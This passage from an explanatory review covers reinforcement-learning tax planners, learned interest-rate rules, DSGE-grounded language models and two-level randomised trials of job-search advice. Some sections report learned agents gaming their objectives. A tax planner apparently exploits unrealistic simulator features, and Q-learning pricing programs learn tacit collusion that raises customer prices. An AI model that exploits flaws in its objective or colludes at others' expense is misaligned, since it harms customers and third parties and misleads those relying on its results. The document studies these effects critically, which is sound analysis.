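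Each side therefore changes the problem that the other is trying to solve. Two-level reinforcement learning trains both together but staggers their progress. Researchers at Salesforce and Harvard developed the best-known example, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The AI Economist*. The revised version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues' *The AI Economist* (2021), trains the two sides in this order:

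1. The workers practise without taxes. Effort costs them little at first and more later, because beginners who tire themselves out for no income tend to settle on doing nothing.
2. Taxes begin at nearly random rates, under a ceiling that rises from 10% to 100%. The workers can see the current rates, so they learn how to respond to many different schedules.
3. The planner gradually becomes free to favour the rates that raise its score.
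4. The workers and the planner keep adjusting to each other for the rest of about a billion simulated steps.

### The AI Economist's world and its results

The simulated world is a small grid with water, wood and stone. Agents gather and trade wood and stone, and earn coins by building houses from one unit of each. The 2020 experiments had four agents, which differed mainly in skill. The least skilled received 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. The agents were not programmed with roles, but after training the less skilled ones mostly gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought them and built houses.

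One run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents. In the 2021 version, each rate can take 21 values, spaced five percentage points apart, which gives 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible schedules.

The researchers wrote the economy's rules by hand and adjusted skills and the penalty for effort until incomes roughly resembled those in the United States. Only the behaviour of the agents and the planner is learned.

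The main objective is equality multiplied by total income. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same number of coins and 0 when one agent has them all. These made-up cases show how the planner weighs the two:

| Coins held by the four agents | Total | Equality | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 667 |
| 150, 200, 250, 300 | 900 | 0.81 | 733 |
| 150, 150, 150, 150 | 600 | 1.00 | 600 |

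The agents dislike work, but this objective counts only coins, so a tax that made everyone work much harder for slightly more coins would score higher. In 2021, the researchers trained planners on a second objective, an average of the agents' utility that subtracts effort and gives poorer agents more weight.

They compared the learned taxes with no taxes, with the US federal schedule, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The Saez formula sets the tax rate at each income level to

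(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + α*e*)

where *G* is how much society values an extra coin for people above that income, relative to the average person, and α is larger when fewer people earn far more than that income. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly income responds to tax: with an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise in the share of income that people keep raises their income by 0.5%. If *G* is 0.4, α is 2 and *e* is 0.5, the rate is 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%.

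In the 2020 experiments, the learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, the next best system. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%. In the 2021 experiments, the learned taxes outscored the formula by about 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. On the second objective, they outscored it by about 8% with four agents and only 2% with ten.

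Part of the drop between the two papers may come from a fairer comparison, because the 2020 paper estimated the elasticity from agents' recent incomes, whereas the 2021 paper searched for the value that made the Saez formula perform best. The formula was still at a disadvantage on the main objective, equality times income, because Saez did not design it to maximise that. In one of the larger layouts, the learned taxes did not significantly outperform the US federal schedule on the same objective.

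Zheng and colleagues tested the method in a case where economists know the right answer. They simulated 100 workers who each choose their hours once and do not affect one another, as the Saez formula assumes. The learned taxes closely matched the formula's.

### Tax avoidance and effects on other agents

High-earning agents learned to avoid tax by alternating years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins of yearly income and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 40 + 40 = 80. If it earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second, it pays 40 + 20 = 60. High earners alternated their income under both the Saez taxes and the learned ones, but not under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and alternating would increase their tax.

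The planner did not eliminate tax avoidance. In the 2021 four-agent simulation, its highest rates applied to incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its rates between 160 and 510 were among the lowest, so agents could still lower their tax by alternating between low and high incomes. Incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64% more common than under the other tax systems. The learned taxes still scored highest, because the planner had trained with agents who were learning to avoid tax and its score already reflected the lost revenue.

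The simulation shows little about how unstable incomes would affect people. An agent's utility depends on the coins it has accumulated, and it has no rent or food to pay for, so a year without income does it almost no harm. In a real economy, only people with savings or access to credit could easily avoid tax this way.

Taxes on high earners also affected agents who did not pay them. In the four-agent world, only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket went up, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. The standard definition of elasticity excludes this general-equilibrium effect because it covers only how people respond to their own tax rate.

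A typical regression on the agents' taxes and incomes would give an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez formula performed best with a value of about 3. In the worked example above, using the higher value would lower the tax rate from 26% to 9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two elasticities to interactions among agents.

They argue from such results that simulation can find responses that formulas miss, and the evidence supports them for this formula. The evidence is weaker against economic theory in general, because Heckman and colleagues' tuition model used equations and still captured effects on people who never received the subsidy. Simulation is more useful when a response depends on timing, location and trade in ways that would be hard to write down beforehand.

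### Behaviour outside the permitted actions

An agent in the 2021 version has 50 possible actions. It can move in four directions, make one of 44 offers to buy or sell, build a house, or do nothing. It cannot emigrate, hide income, take out a loan or train for a better job. Even if the planner chose a tax that would drive real builders abroad, the simulations would show no emigration. The experiments can therefore show only side effects that arise from the actions the designers included.

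Learned agents may also miss responses available to them. When people played a version of the game, they often blocked rivals from resources, which the simulated agents could have done but had not learned to do.

A small population can also distort how agents respond to tax. The simulation shares revenue equally, so with four agents, each one gets back a quarter of the tax it pays. A 60% tax rate then costs an agent only 45% of each extra coin. The figure would be 54% with ten agents and almost 60% in a country of millions. A given tax rate therefore discourages work less in the four-agent simulation than it would in a large population.

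Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each policy. This holds for the choices the agents can make, but how strongly they respond still depends on effort costs and a utility function that the researchers chose. Matching the US income distribution does not determine those values, since two economies can have the same incomes today and respond differently to a tax rise.

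In his survey, Rawat calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive". He notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on the choice of objective and on leaving out behaviour beyond the modelled actions. Zheng and colleagues say that their own results are not ready for use as real policy, and that the simulated worlds are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the learned tax schedules. A finance ministry would therefore struggle to judge whether a missing response, such as emigration, would reverse the advice.

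The researchers chose to measure several outcomes outside the objective, such as the price of materials and each agent's income from trade. This is how they found the loss to the low-skilled agents, since the planner's score alone would not have shown who lost.

### Multiple equilibria and larger economies

An economy can settle into more than one stable state. If most firms hire, workers have money to spend and hiring is profitable, but if few firms hire, too few people can afford the goods and hiring loses money. Each state is an equilibrium because no single firm gains by acting differently. A tax might raise wages in one and bankrupt firms in the other, so the side effects of a planner's policy can depend on which equilibrium the learning agents reach.

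Rawat describes a 2022 study by Curry and colleagues that simulated 100 people who work and consume, 10 firms that set prices and wages, and a government that sets taxes. When the economy could export, training led to several qualitatively different equilibria. When the consumers, firms and government learned independently, they developed only trivial behaviour, so the researchers had to introduce their training in stages to get a functioning economy.

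To test each result, Curry and colleagues froze every agent but one and trained that one further to see how much it could gain. If the gain is small, and the extra training was good enough to find a larger one, the economy is close to an equilibrium. The test does not show whether a real economy would be in the same equilibrium.

Rawat criticises the AI Economist and similar studies for letting the starting conditions determine which equilibrium a simulation reaches, without testing how much this matters. The 2021 results are averages over ten random starts, or five in some layouts, but all runs followed the same training sequence. Averages can also hide whether runs ended in different kinds of economy.

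The tax rates that a planner learned depended on the layout of the simulated world. In four layouts with ten agents, water divided the world in two, and only one half had both wood and stone. When the two most skilled agents lived in the richer half, a planner that maximised equality times income set lower rates on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on incomes below 84. When they lived in the poorer half, it set higher rates on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on those below 84. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that their method adapts. But they trained a new planner for each layout, so the results do not measure how much harm one layout's taxes would do in another. A government that relied on an inaccurate layout could be advised to set lower rates on higher incomes when it should set higher ones, or the opposite.

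Experiments with the climate model RICE-N also show that design affects results. The model simulates regions of the world that choose how much to save, trade and cut emissions. Rawat reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave these regions two ways to negotiate. In the first, each pair of regions exchanged offers. In the second, regions could join a club that put tariffs on imports from non-members. The climate and economic outcomes differed materially, even though the underlying economy was the same.

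Each region's reward was its own consumption, but that study also measured other outcomes. Both kinds of negotiation slowed warming, slightly lowered production and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly. However, Zhang and colleagues warned that a uniform border tariff could act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer ones shared money or technology. This side effect is easy to overlook in a global average.

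Larger simulations do not necessarily give more credible numbers. In a 2025 study by Mi and colleagues, a planner set taxes for up to 1,000 simulated households in an economy calibrated to US data. According to Rawat, GDP per person under the planner was four times as high as under the Saez formula and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US federal schedule. No known tax reform has multiplied a country's output by nineteen. More likely, the planner exploited an unrealistic feature of the simulation, or the federal schedule fits the simulated economy badly. An optimiser would tend to exploit unrealistic features for the same reason that it selects overestimates.

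### Learned interest-rate rules

For interest rates, researchers can fit the simulated economy to decades of data. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, used quarterly US figures from 1955 to 2025 to estimate

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bi*ₜ + shock

where *x* contains inflation, unemployment and the output gap (how far output is from its sustainable level), and *i* is the interest rate. They then compared nine learning methods with simpler policies in simulations of up to 20 years. Each quarter, the standard methods could raise the rate by half a point, cut it by half a point or leave it alone. The reward was minus the following loss:

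(inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in rate)²

Tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, was the most successful. It divides the possible states of the economy into 1,512 cells. For each cell, it stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow each of the three actions, with later rewards discounted by 1% a quarter. For example, if the estimate for an action is −600, the action brings a reward of −10, and the best estimate in the next cell is −580, the program calculates a target of −10 + 0.99 × (−580) = −584.2. It then moves the original estimate a tenth of the way towards the target, to about −598.4, and repeats the process over many simulated quarters.

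| Policy | Average total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network (a neural network instead of a table) | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
| Never change the rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA (another table-based method) | −786 | 447 |

The gap of 66 between the first two methods in the ranking could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues tested each policy in 100 to 200 simulations, which makes the gap only about 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors if the simulations were independent. They call the size of this difference negligible. Q-learning also did only moderately better than never changing the rate, so a more sophisticated method could not have gained much.

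Wang and colleagues break the loss down into inflation, unemployment and rate changes, all of which are in the reward. Q-learning had a lower inflation loss than the Taylor rule (8.63 compared with 9.85) and a slightly higher unemployment loss (2.62 compared with 2.56). The model has no variables for house prices, bank failures or the incomes of borrowers, so the experiment could not detect side effects on them.

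They also trained and tested every policy in the same estimated model, and they acknowledge that the results therefore measure how well each method optimises under known conditions, not how well it copes with structural change. They estimated the model with a simple regression on the Federal Reserve's own decisions, the kind of data that produced the price puzzle. If confounding gave the estimated effect of interest rates the wrong sign, a better optimiser would only fit its policy more closely to that error.

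Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024) did test their rules outside the models they were trained in. As Rawat reports, they fitted linear and neural-network models to US data from 1987 to mid-2007 and trained interest-rate rules inside them. The best linear rule lowered the central bank's loss by more than 35% compared with common Taylor-style rules and with actual policy, and a neural-network rule lowered it by 43%. In eleven other models of the economy, inflation and output varied less under the learned rules than under the Taylor-style rules.

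This is better evidence of robustness than a high score in the original simulator, and it contrasts with Orphanides and Williams's test, in which the optimal policy failed when people had to learn. But the eleven models are of a kind that usually assumes people understand the policy, so they may not include the learning that caused that failure. The check also covers only inflation and output, which central banks already target, so it gives little evidence about other effects.

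More elaborate policymakers can have a different kind of effect. Khundadze and Semmler (2025) trained one to stabilise inflation, output and debt in a simulated eurozone with a northern and a southern bloc. Rawat reports that it was more robust than a standard control method to shocks that hit the blocs differently, and that transfers between the blocs emerged in the policy it learned. Taxpayers in the paying bloc would surely consider these transfers important in their own right.

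### Language models as policymakers, and economic world models

A language model can give economic advice that sounds sensible without working out its consequences. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) proposes training one on those consequences. The researchers connected a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to six models of the US and other economies. Most of the six are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are structural models that many central banks use.

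At each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy and a summary of how economic news has changed. It chooses a policy lever and the size of the change. The simulator applies the change, advances one period and returns the new state and a loss. The loss is the weighted sum of squared distances from targets such as 2% inflation. The reward rises when the loss falls and includes a penalty for large interventions. The model makes four decisions in each training run.

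In a planned test of transfer, a language model trained in some simulators would set policy in one it has never seen. Dubey and colleagues plan to report the result for each simulator, including the worst, instead of a single average. That would help find mispredicted effects, since a policy that helps in five simulators and does harm in the sixth deserves closer study. As of October 2026, however, the paper has no results for any trained policy, and the table cells for them are marked "TBD".

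The researchers have tested the connection to the simulators and scored some actions that they chose by hand. These scores reveal a problem with the reward:

| Situation and action | Size | Loss without action | Loss with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, rate cut | 0.05 | 216 | 219 |
| Recession, rate cut | 0.50 | 216 | 248 |
| Stagflation, rate rise, more weight on inflation | 0.05 | 334 | 333 |
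| Stagflation, rate rise, standard weights | 0.50 | 369 | 378 |
| Rising costs, rate rise | 0.25 | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Here, a rate cut in a recession raised the loss, although most economists would expect it to help. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the score covers too short a period to include the later benefits. A language model trained on this score might learn to do nothing. Dubey and colleagues also conclude that whether a rate rise helps in stagflation (high inflation with weak output) can depend on the weights. But the two stagflation rows differ in both the weights and the size of the rate rise, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

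The six simulators also differ in the outcomes they can show. Unemployment is a main target in only two, and one has output and consumption as its main targets but not inflation. An analyst who moves a policy from one simulator to another may miss some side effects because the second does not track them.

Mi, Ming and colleagues built an economic world model, a simulator that predicts how the whole economy will respond to a policy. They propose that governments could use one to try out policies before adopting them. They tested only how closely the simulated economy follows US data and whether a language model finds higher-scoring policies when it can consult the simulation.

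The second test uses the same simulator both to help choose the policy and to evaluate it. The reported welfare gain could therefore include simulator errors that happen to favour the chosen policy, as well as any real improvement. The fall in GDP, which was not part of the objective, comes from the same simulator and may be equally wrong.

The researchers came closest to changing the simulator when they compared their model with the older 1999 model. Early government borrowing raises output in one model and lowers it in the other, and a finance minister who had used only one would not have known this.

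## Trials that measure effects on people outside the target group

Simulated households can respond to a policy only in the ways their designers allowed. Trials with real people can reveal other responses, but an ordinary trial mismeasures an intervention's effect when the intervention also affects the comparison group.

### How an ordinary trial misses displacement

Suppose a government tests job-search advice in areas with 1,000 job seekers each. In some areas, 500 job seekers get advice, and 22% of them find work, compared with 18% of the other 500. In areas where nobody gets advice, 20% find work.

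The advice shifted ten jobs from other people to advised people, an effect economists call displacement. In total, 110 advised people and 90 others had jobs, the same 200 as in an area without advice. The usual comparison between the two groups, 22% against 18%, shows a gain of 4 percentage points but misses the loss to the others.

Data from the half-advised areas alone are not enough to detect the problem. The figures would also be 22% and 18% if only 18% of people would have found work without the advice and the advice had created 20 new jobs.

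Two-level randomisation supplies the missing comparison. A first lottery decides what share of job seekers in each area will get advice, with a share of zero in some areas. A second lottery picks the individuals. The analyst can then estimate

chance of finding work = base rate + β × (assigned to advice) + δ × (lives in an area with advice)

In the example, the base rate is 20%, β is 4 points and δ is −2 points. The ordinary trial measures β, or 4 points. The true effect on people who get the advice is β + δ, or 2 points, and the effect on their neighbours is δ, or −2 points. With half the people in each group, the average effect is zero.

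Effects on outsiders are hard to measure precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an outcome's rate from 20% to 18%, a trial needs about 6,000 people in each group if their outcomes are independent. But people in the same area share a labour market. If 1% of the variation in outcomes comes from where people live, and the trial includes 100 people from each area, it needs about 12,000 people from 120 areas in each group.

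### Job-placement help in France

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* to test a French programme for graduates under 30 who had struggled to find work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant a counsellor and earned up to €2,100 if the participant found a lasting job and kept it for six months. The programme used no algorithm, but if a model recommended more help for some job seekers, that help could displace others in the same way.

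The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, a lottery assigned one market to each of five treated shares (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). They surveyed people eight months after the lottery, and their 2012 discussion paper gives detailed results for the 11,806 who did not report having a job at the start. In markets without the programme, about 38% of these people had a stable job by then, meaning a permanent contract or one of at least six months. The table shows effects on the share with a stable job in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

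| Group | Offered help, compared with others in the same areas (β) | Not offered help, compared with untreated areas (δ) | Offered help, compared with untreated areas (β + δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +2.5 (1.2) | −2.1 (1.3) | +0.3 (1.1) |
| Men | +3.7 (1.8) | −4.3 (2.0) | −0.6 (1.8) |
| Women | +1.9 (1.4) | −1.0 (1.8) | +0.9 (1.6) |

An ordinary trial would have reported the 2.5-point gain. The gain nearly disappears when the people who got help are compared with people in areas where nobody did. The evidence that the program harmed those who did not get help is weaker than the point estimates suggest, because the 95% interval for men and women combined runs from about −4.6 to 0.4 points, which includes zero. The result is statistically significant for men, but Crépon and colleagues had not expected the sexes to differ and have no solid explanation for the difference.

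Displacement should also grow with the share of people treated. The estimated losses rise from 1.2 points in the 25% areas to 2.6 in the 50% areas and 3.9 in the 75% areas, but the differences could easily be due to chance. They are hard to detect partly because the eligible graduates were only about 19% of young job seekers, so the share of young job seekers assigned to the programme differed by less than ten points between the 25% and 75% areas. In addition, only 43% of those in the table who were offered the programme took part.

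Whether helping one person harms another depends on how employers respond. In the standard theory of job search, firms create more jobs when applicants search harder, so nobody loses out. In the model Crépon and colleagues use, firms have a fixed amount of another input, such as equipment or managers. Each extra worker then adds less than the one before, and firms do not expand enough to absorb all the extra applicants. This model predicts more displacement when jobs are scarce. Among people who entered the trial as the 2008 recession approached, those without an offer lost 7.7 points (standard error 3.0) in areas with high unemployment, compared with 0.9 points (1.4) elsewhere.

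Crépon and colleagues also calculated the programme's net effect on jobs. For every 1,000 people who took part, 36 found a stable job within eight months because of it. The same areas had about 2,300 untreated people for every 1,000 participants, and an estimated loss of 2.1 percentage points among them amounts to 48 jobs. The net result is a loss of 12 jobs, but they warn against taking this figure seriously because the margin of error includes zero. An evaluation that ignored displacement would have reported 57 jobs gained per 1,000 participants and none lost.

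By 12 months, both the gain in stable jobs and the estimated loss had almost disappeared, and surveys up to 20 months found no lasting benefit. The intervention seems mainly to have helped some people find work a few months sooner while causing others to find it later.

The researchers had no data on people who did not qualify for the programme but may have competed for the same jobs, such as job seekers with less education. In occupations where eligible graduates made up a larger share of the competition, untreated graduates lost more fixed-term jobs of at least six months. This suggests that in other occupations some of the loss fell on people outside the survey.

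Earlier studies had reached mixed conclusions. Crépon and colleagues describe a study of a British programme for unemployed young people that found no significant effect on ineligible people in the same areas, and a study of a Danish programme that found hints of substantial harm. Neither study randomised the share of people treated in each area.

### Automated advice in Denmark

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, tested automated advice in a trial covering all of Denmark's recipients of unemployment benefit, about 92,000 people. They all had to log in to the employment service's website at least once a week. There, some saw suggestions of other occupations to try, some saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had already listed, and some saw both. A control group saw only general information about the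 site.

The system was rule-based, with no model of how its advice would affect earnings and no optimiser to choose the advice. For each occupation, the researchers counted which other occupations unemployed people had moved into between 2013 and 2016, and kept the five most common. They dropped those with too few vacancies or with educational barriers, and the site showed up to three of the remaining occupations.

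The researchers assigned Denmark's 98 municipalities to three levels of coverage: nobody in ten of them, 60% of job seekers in 44, and 90% in the other 44. Because people also look for work nearby, the researchers measured each person's exposure as the share of job seekers treated in the home municipality and the municipalities bordering it. This share ranged from 10% to 91%.

In a simple comparison of people with and without advice, the effects looked small. Over 12 months, vacancy information raised earnings by 1.9%, and the occupational suggestions had no significant effect. But where fewer than half of job seekers got any advice, each kind on its own raised hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5%. The January 2023 version of the paper gives the same figure. Advised people did no better than the control group where more than three-quarters of job seekers got advice.

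The estimates show how the effects change as more job seekers get advice. Let *t* be the share who get it. For the occupational suggestions, the estimated change in hours worked over the year is 82.3 − 100.5*t* for an advised person and 16.9*t* for anyone else, compared with a person in an area where nobody gets advice. Average hours worked are about 775. The table covers the case where everyone who gets advice gets occupational suggestions.

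| Share advised | Advised person | Unadvised person | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +57 | +4 | +17 |
| 50% | +32 | +8 | +20 |
| 75% | +7 | +13 | +8 |
| 90% | −8 | +15 | −6 |

On these figures, the average benefit is largest when about 42% of people get advice and is gone by about 84%. A pilot that advised 10% of people would still show a gap of about 71 hours between advised and unadvised people, which would make a national launch look very attractive. The 42% and 84% figures are not reliable, because the estimated benefit to unadvised people is smaller than its standard error. If that benefit were zero, the average benefit would be gone at 70%.

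The estimated losses in the French trial fell on people who did not receive help, while in Denmark they fell on other recipients. Altmann and colleagues trace the Danish losses to job applications. People who received advice applied to occupations with more vacancies per job seeker, which is a good strategy for one person. But people with similar profiles got similar suggestions, so they competed with one another in high-coverage areas. Job seekers without advice faced less competition in the occupations that the advised group had moved away from.

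A second trial would be useful before anyone relies on the size of these effects. Areas with coverage below half are nearly all in or next to the ten untreated municipalities, so the large gains depend on a small part of the country. The suggestions also raised the share of applications to recommended occupations only from 26.5% to about 27.1% in the first four weeks, which seems a small change to produce a 10% rise in hours. However, existing differences between areas are a less likely explanation for the result, because people who had been unemployed a year before the trial did no better or worse, within the margin of error, in areas that later had high coverage.

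The trial covered everyone on unemployment benefit, so it missed fewer competitors than the French one. It still left out people who looked for work without claiming benefit, such as employees who wanted to change jobs. Follow-up lasted 12 months and ended just before Denmark's first Covid lockdown, so the trial did not measure slower changes, such as firms opening more vacancies once they receive more suitable applicants.

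In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) report that suggestions built into an online job search led to large gains in stable employment and earnings for people who had been out of work for a long time. A government that wanted to offer this service to every job seeker would still need to know how much of the gain would remain when everyone had it.

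### Recommended employers and crowded vacancies

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender used in France that comes closer to a learned model with an optimiser. The researchers used a model estimated from data, and chose which firms to recommend to each person so as to maximise total potential employment. They randomised on both sides of the market, with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. They found that applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm.

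The recommendations raised job-finding rates by 1%, so if 200 out of 1,000 people would have found work anyway, two more would find work with the recommendations. The effect was small because people sent only modestly more applications to the firms recommended to them. An earlier version, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2022), covered 1.2 million job seekers and 100,000 establishments. It reported a 2% rise for women and attributed at least part of it to greater search effort, while the 2024 version attributes its 1% rise to better targeting.

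When people apply to more firms, they add to the competition for existing jobs, but if they apply to firms that need them, they may fill vacancies that would have stayed empty. A firm that hires a recommended applicant may still have turned somebody else away, so a high success rate does not establish that total employment rose.

Maximising total employment is a different objective from finding the best vacancy for each person. Suppose three employers have one vacancy each, and a model estimates the chance that each of three applicants would be suitable:

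| Applicant | Hospital | School | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Chloe | 70% | 40% | 30% |

A recommender that ranks vacancies for each person separately sends all three applicants to the hospital, which can hire only one of them. This crowding would occur even if every estimate in the table were correct, because each ranking doesn't account for the other applicants. Sending Ana to the school, Ben to the warehouse and Chloe to the hospital would give an expected 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.1 hires.

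The recommender in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) works in the first way, and its designers deliberately leave congestion out. They explain that avoiding it would require solving one assignment problem for everyone, with a limit on how often each vacancy can appear. Among the remedies they cite is the work of Bied and colleagues (2021), whose *Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport* adapts a method for moving goods from suppliers to buyers at the lowest total cost. *ReCon* (2023) uses the same mathematics. If *d*ᵤᵢ is the cost of matching job seeker *u* with job *i*, and *f*ᵤᵢ is how much of the matching goes to that pair, the method chooses the values of *f* that minimise

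Σ *f*ᵤᵢ *d*ᵤᵢ

summed over all pairs, with fixed totals for each job seeker and each job. In the example, let the cost be the chance that the applicant is unsuitable. Sending Ana, Ben and Chloe to different employers as described costs 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, the lowest of the six ways to give each of them a separate vacancy.

Spreading people out gives Ana and Ben their second-best match, and either might reasonably prefer a recommender that considers only their own interests. The calculation covers only people who use the service. If a fourth person, who never visits the site, would have got the warehouse job, sending Ben there may displace them.

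The Danish design could test whether a crowding-aware recommender raises total employment more than an ordinary one. An employment service would give the crowding-aware recommender to 90% of job seekers in some areas and the ordinary one to 90% in others, then compare total employment between the two groups of areas, counting people who received neither.

### Effects too wide or too slow for a local trial

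Two-level randomisation detects only effects that differ between areas with more and less treatment. If a job programme lowered graduates' wages by 1% in every area of the country, comparing areas would not reveal the fall. The losses in Heckman and colleagues' tuition model came through national wages and taxes, so a trial of this kind would miss most of them.

Effects that cross local boundaries also distort the results. If treated job seekers take jobs in an untreated area, employment there falls, and displacement looks smaller than it is. Crépon and colleagues considered this a minor problem, partly because only 17% of eligible young people who found work had to move for it. A government could use larger areas to contain these effects, but it would then have fewer areas to compare. A trial with five regions has little chance of detecting a 2-point change.

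Some policies cannot vary by area. A central bank, for example, sets one interest rate for a whole currency area, so there are no untreated places for comparison. Taxes and subsidies are easier to vary, if the law permits it and people don't move to areas with better terms.

Even within the study areas, analysts can find effects only on the outcomes they record, and only during the period they record them. Crépon and colleagues measured employment and earnings for up to 20 months. Their surveys would not have shown whether counselling led some people to take jobs that damaged their health, or changed which subjects students chose five years later.

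### Learned policies tested on human players

Few governments would let a reinforcement learning system set real taxes for an experiment, so researchers have tested tax policies from such systems in online games with money at stake. Researchers can observe the effects on everyone in each game's small economy because they all take part.

Zheng and colleagues tested a tax schedule learned in the AI Economist's simulation on people who played a version of the same building game. The original objective was to balance equality and total income. The learned taxes did this clearly better than the Saez formula in simulation, but only about as well with human players. With human players, they still did better than the formula on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players.

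In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues used votes as the objective. In their game, each of four players receives coins and chooses how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows, and a rule divides it among the players. One player may start with much more than the others, so people disagree about what is fair. A player who starts with 10 coins and contributes 5 has given more than one who starts with 2 and contributes 1, but both have given half their coins.

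The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier human players. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule for dividing the fund that would win the most votes from these simulated players, and tested the rule on new people. It rewarded players largely for the share of their own money they contributed, which reduced the initial inequality and penalised those who gave little. Most of the new players preferred it to rules that people had designed.

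The researchers could observe contributions, payouts and votes. The game had no outsiders, such as customers or future taxpayers, whom the players could harm. The objective also left out how strongly people preferred one rule to another. A rule that gave three players one extra coin each and took ten from the fourth could win by three votes to one, and training a system only to win votes would not discourage it from proposing that rule.

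## Observed market-wide effects of pricing algorithms

Firms already use software to set or recommend prices for petrol, flats and goods sold online. These firms aim for their own profit, so what customers pay is a side effect. Price records can show that prices rose after firms adopted the software. They are weaker evidence that the software caused the increase, because firms may adopt it when demand is already growing. They give almost no evidence about intent, because the records look the same whether a firm planned the higher prices or was surprised by them.

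### How software that helps each seller can raise prices for everyone

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day when both charge a low price and €150 when both charge a high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns €180 and the other earns €60. On any single day, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so competition leaves each earning €100.

Now suppose each station responds to a price cut by charging the low price the next day and then returning to the high price. A station that cuts its price earns 180 + 100 = €280 over two days, compared with €300 if it keeps the high price. The cut is worthwhile only if the station values tomorrow's profit at less than 60% of today's. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high in this way without an agreement, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements.

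*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would learn such behaviour without instructions. The study simulated two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Customers buy from one seller or buy nothing. Ordinary competition leads to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.9.

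Each seller used tabular Q-learning, the method that did best in Wang and colleagues' interest-rate simulations. In each round, the program looks up both sellers' prices from the previous round and picks one of 15 prices. There are 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of previous prices, so the program stores 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates of future profit. After each round, it updates only the estimate it has just tested, moving it 15% of the way towards a target that weights future profit by δ. The programs choose at random at first and gradually switch to the price with the highest estimate. As in performative prediction, each program's choices change the data the other learns from.

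With two sellers, profits over 1,000 runs averaged 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. In the two-seller runs where both settled on the same price, that price was 1.78 in almost a fifth of cases.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their earlier level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted future profit of the seller that made it, typically by 3–4%. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to future profit, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%. Up to 12 points of that 16% could come from the limited set of prices.

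Prices were high even when the sellers' software worked well. In about half the runs, neither seller could have earned more by changing its strategy, and on average a seller lost only 0.2% of its profit through imperfect choices. A firm that compared its program with the best possible response would find almost nothing to improve, even though its customers were paying well above the competitive price.

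### Objections about training time and realism

Learning took 850,000 rounds on average at a typical setting. That would take about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they changed them daily. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first.

When trained programs were paired with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Programs trained in advance therefore learn to collude with a new partner faster, but they do not collude immediately. The new partners had also been trained in the same simulated market, and a real market would differ from it.

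According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, but there is no evidence that the method is important or widespread in actual pricing. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened when a competitor entered and left at random. The profit gain fell below 60%, and many price cuts became profitable.

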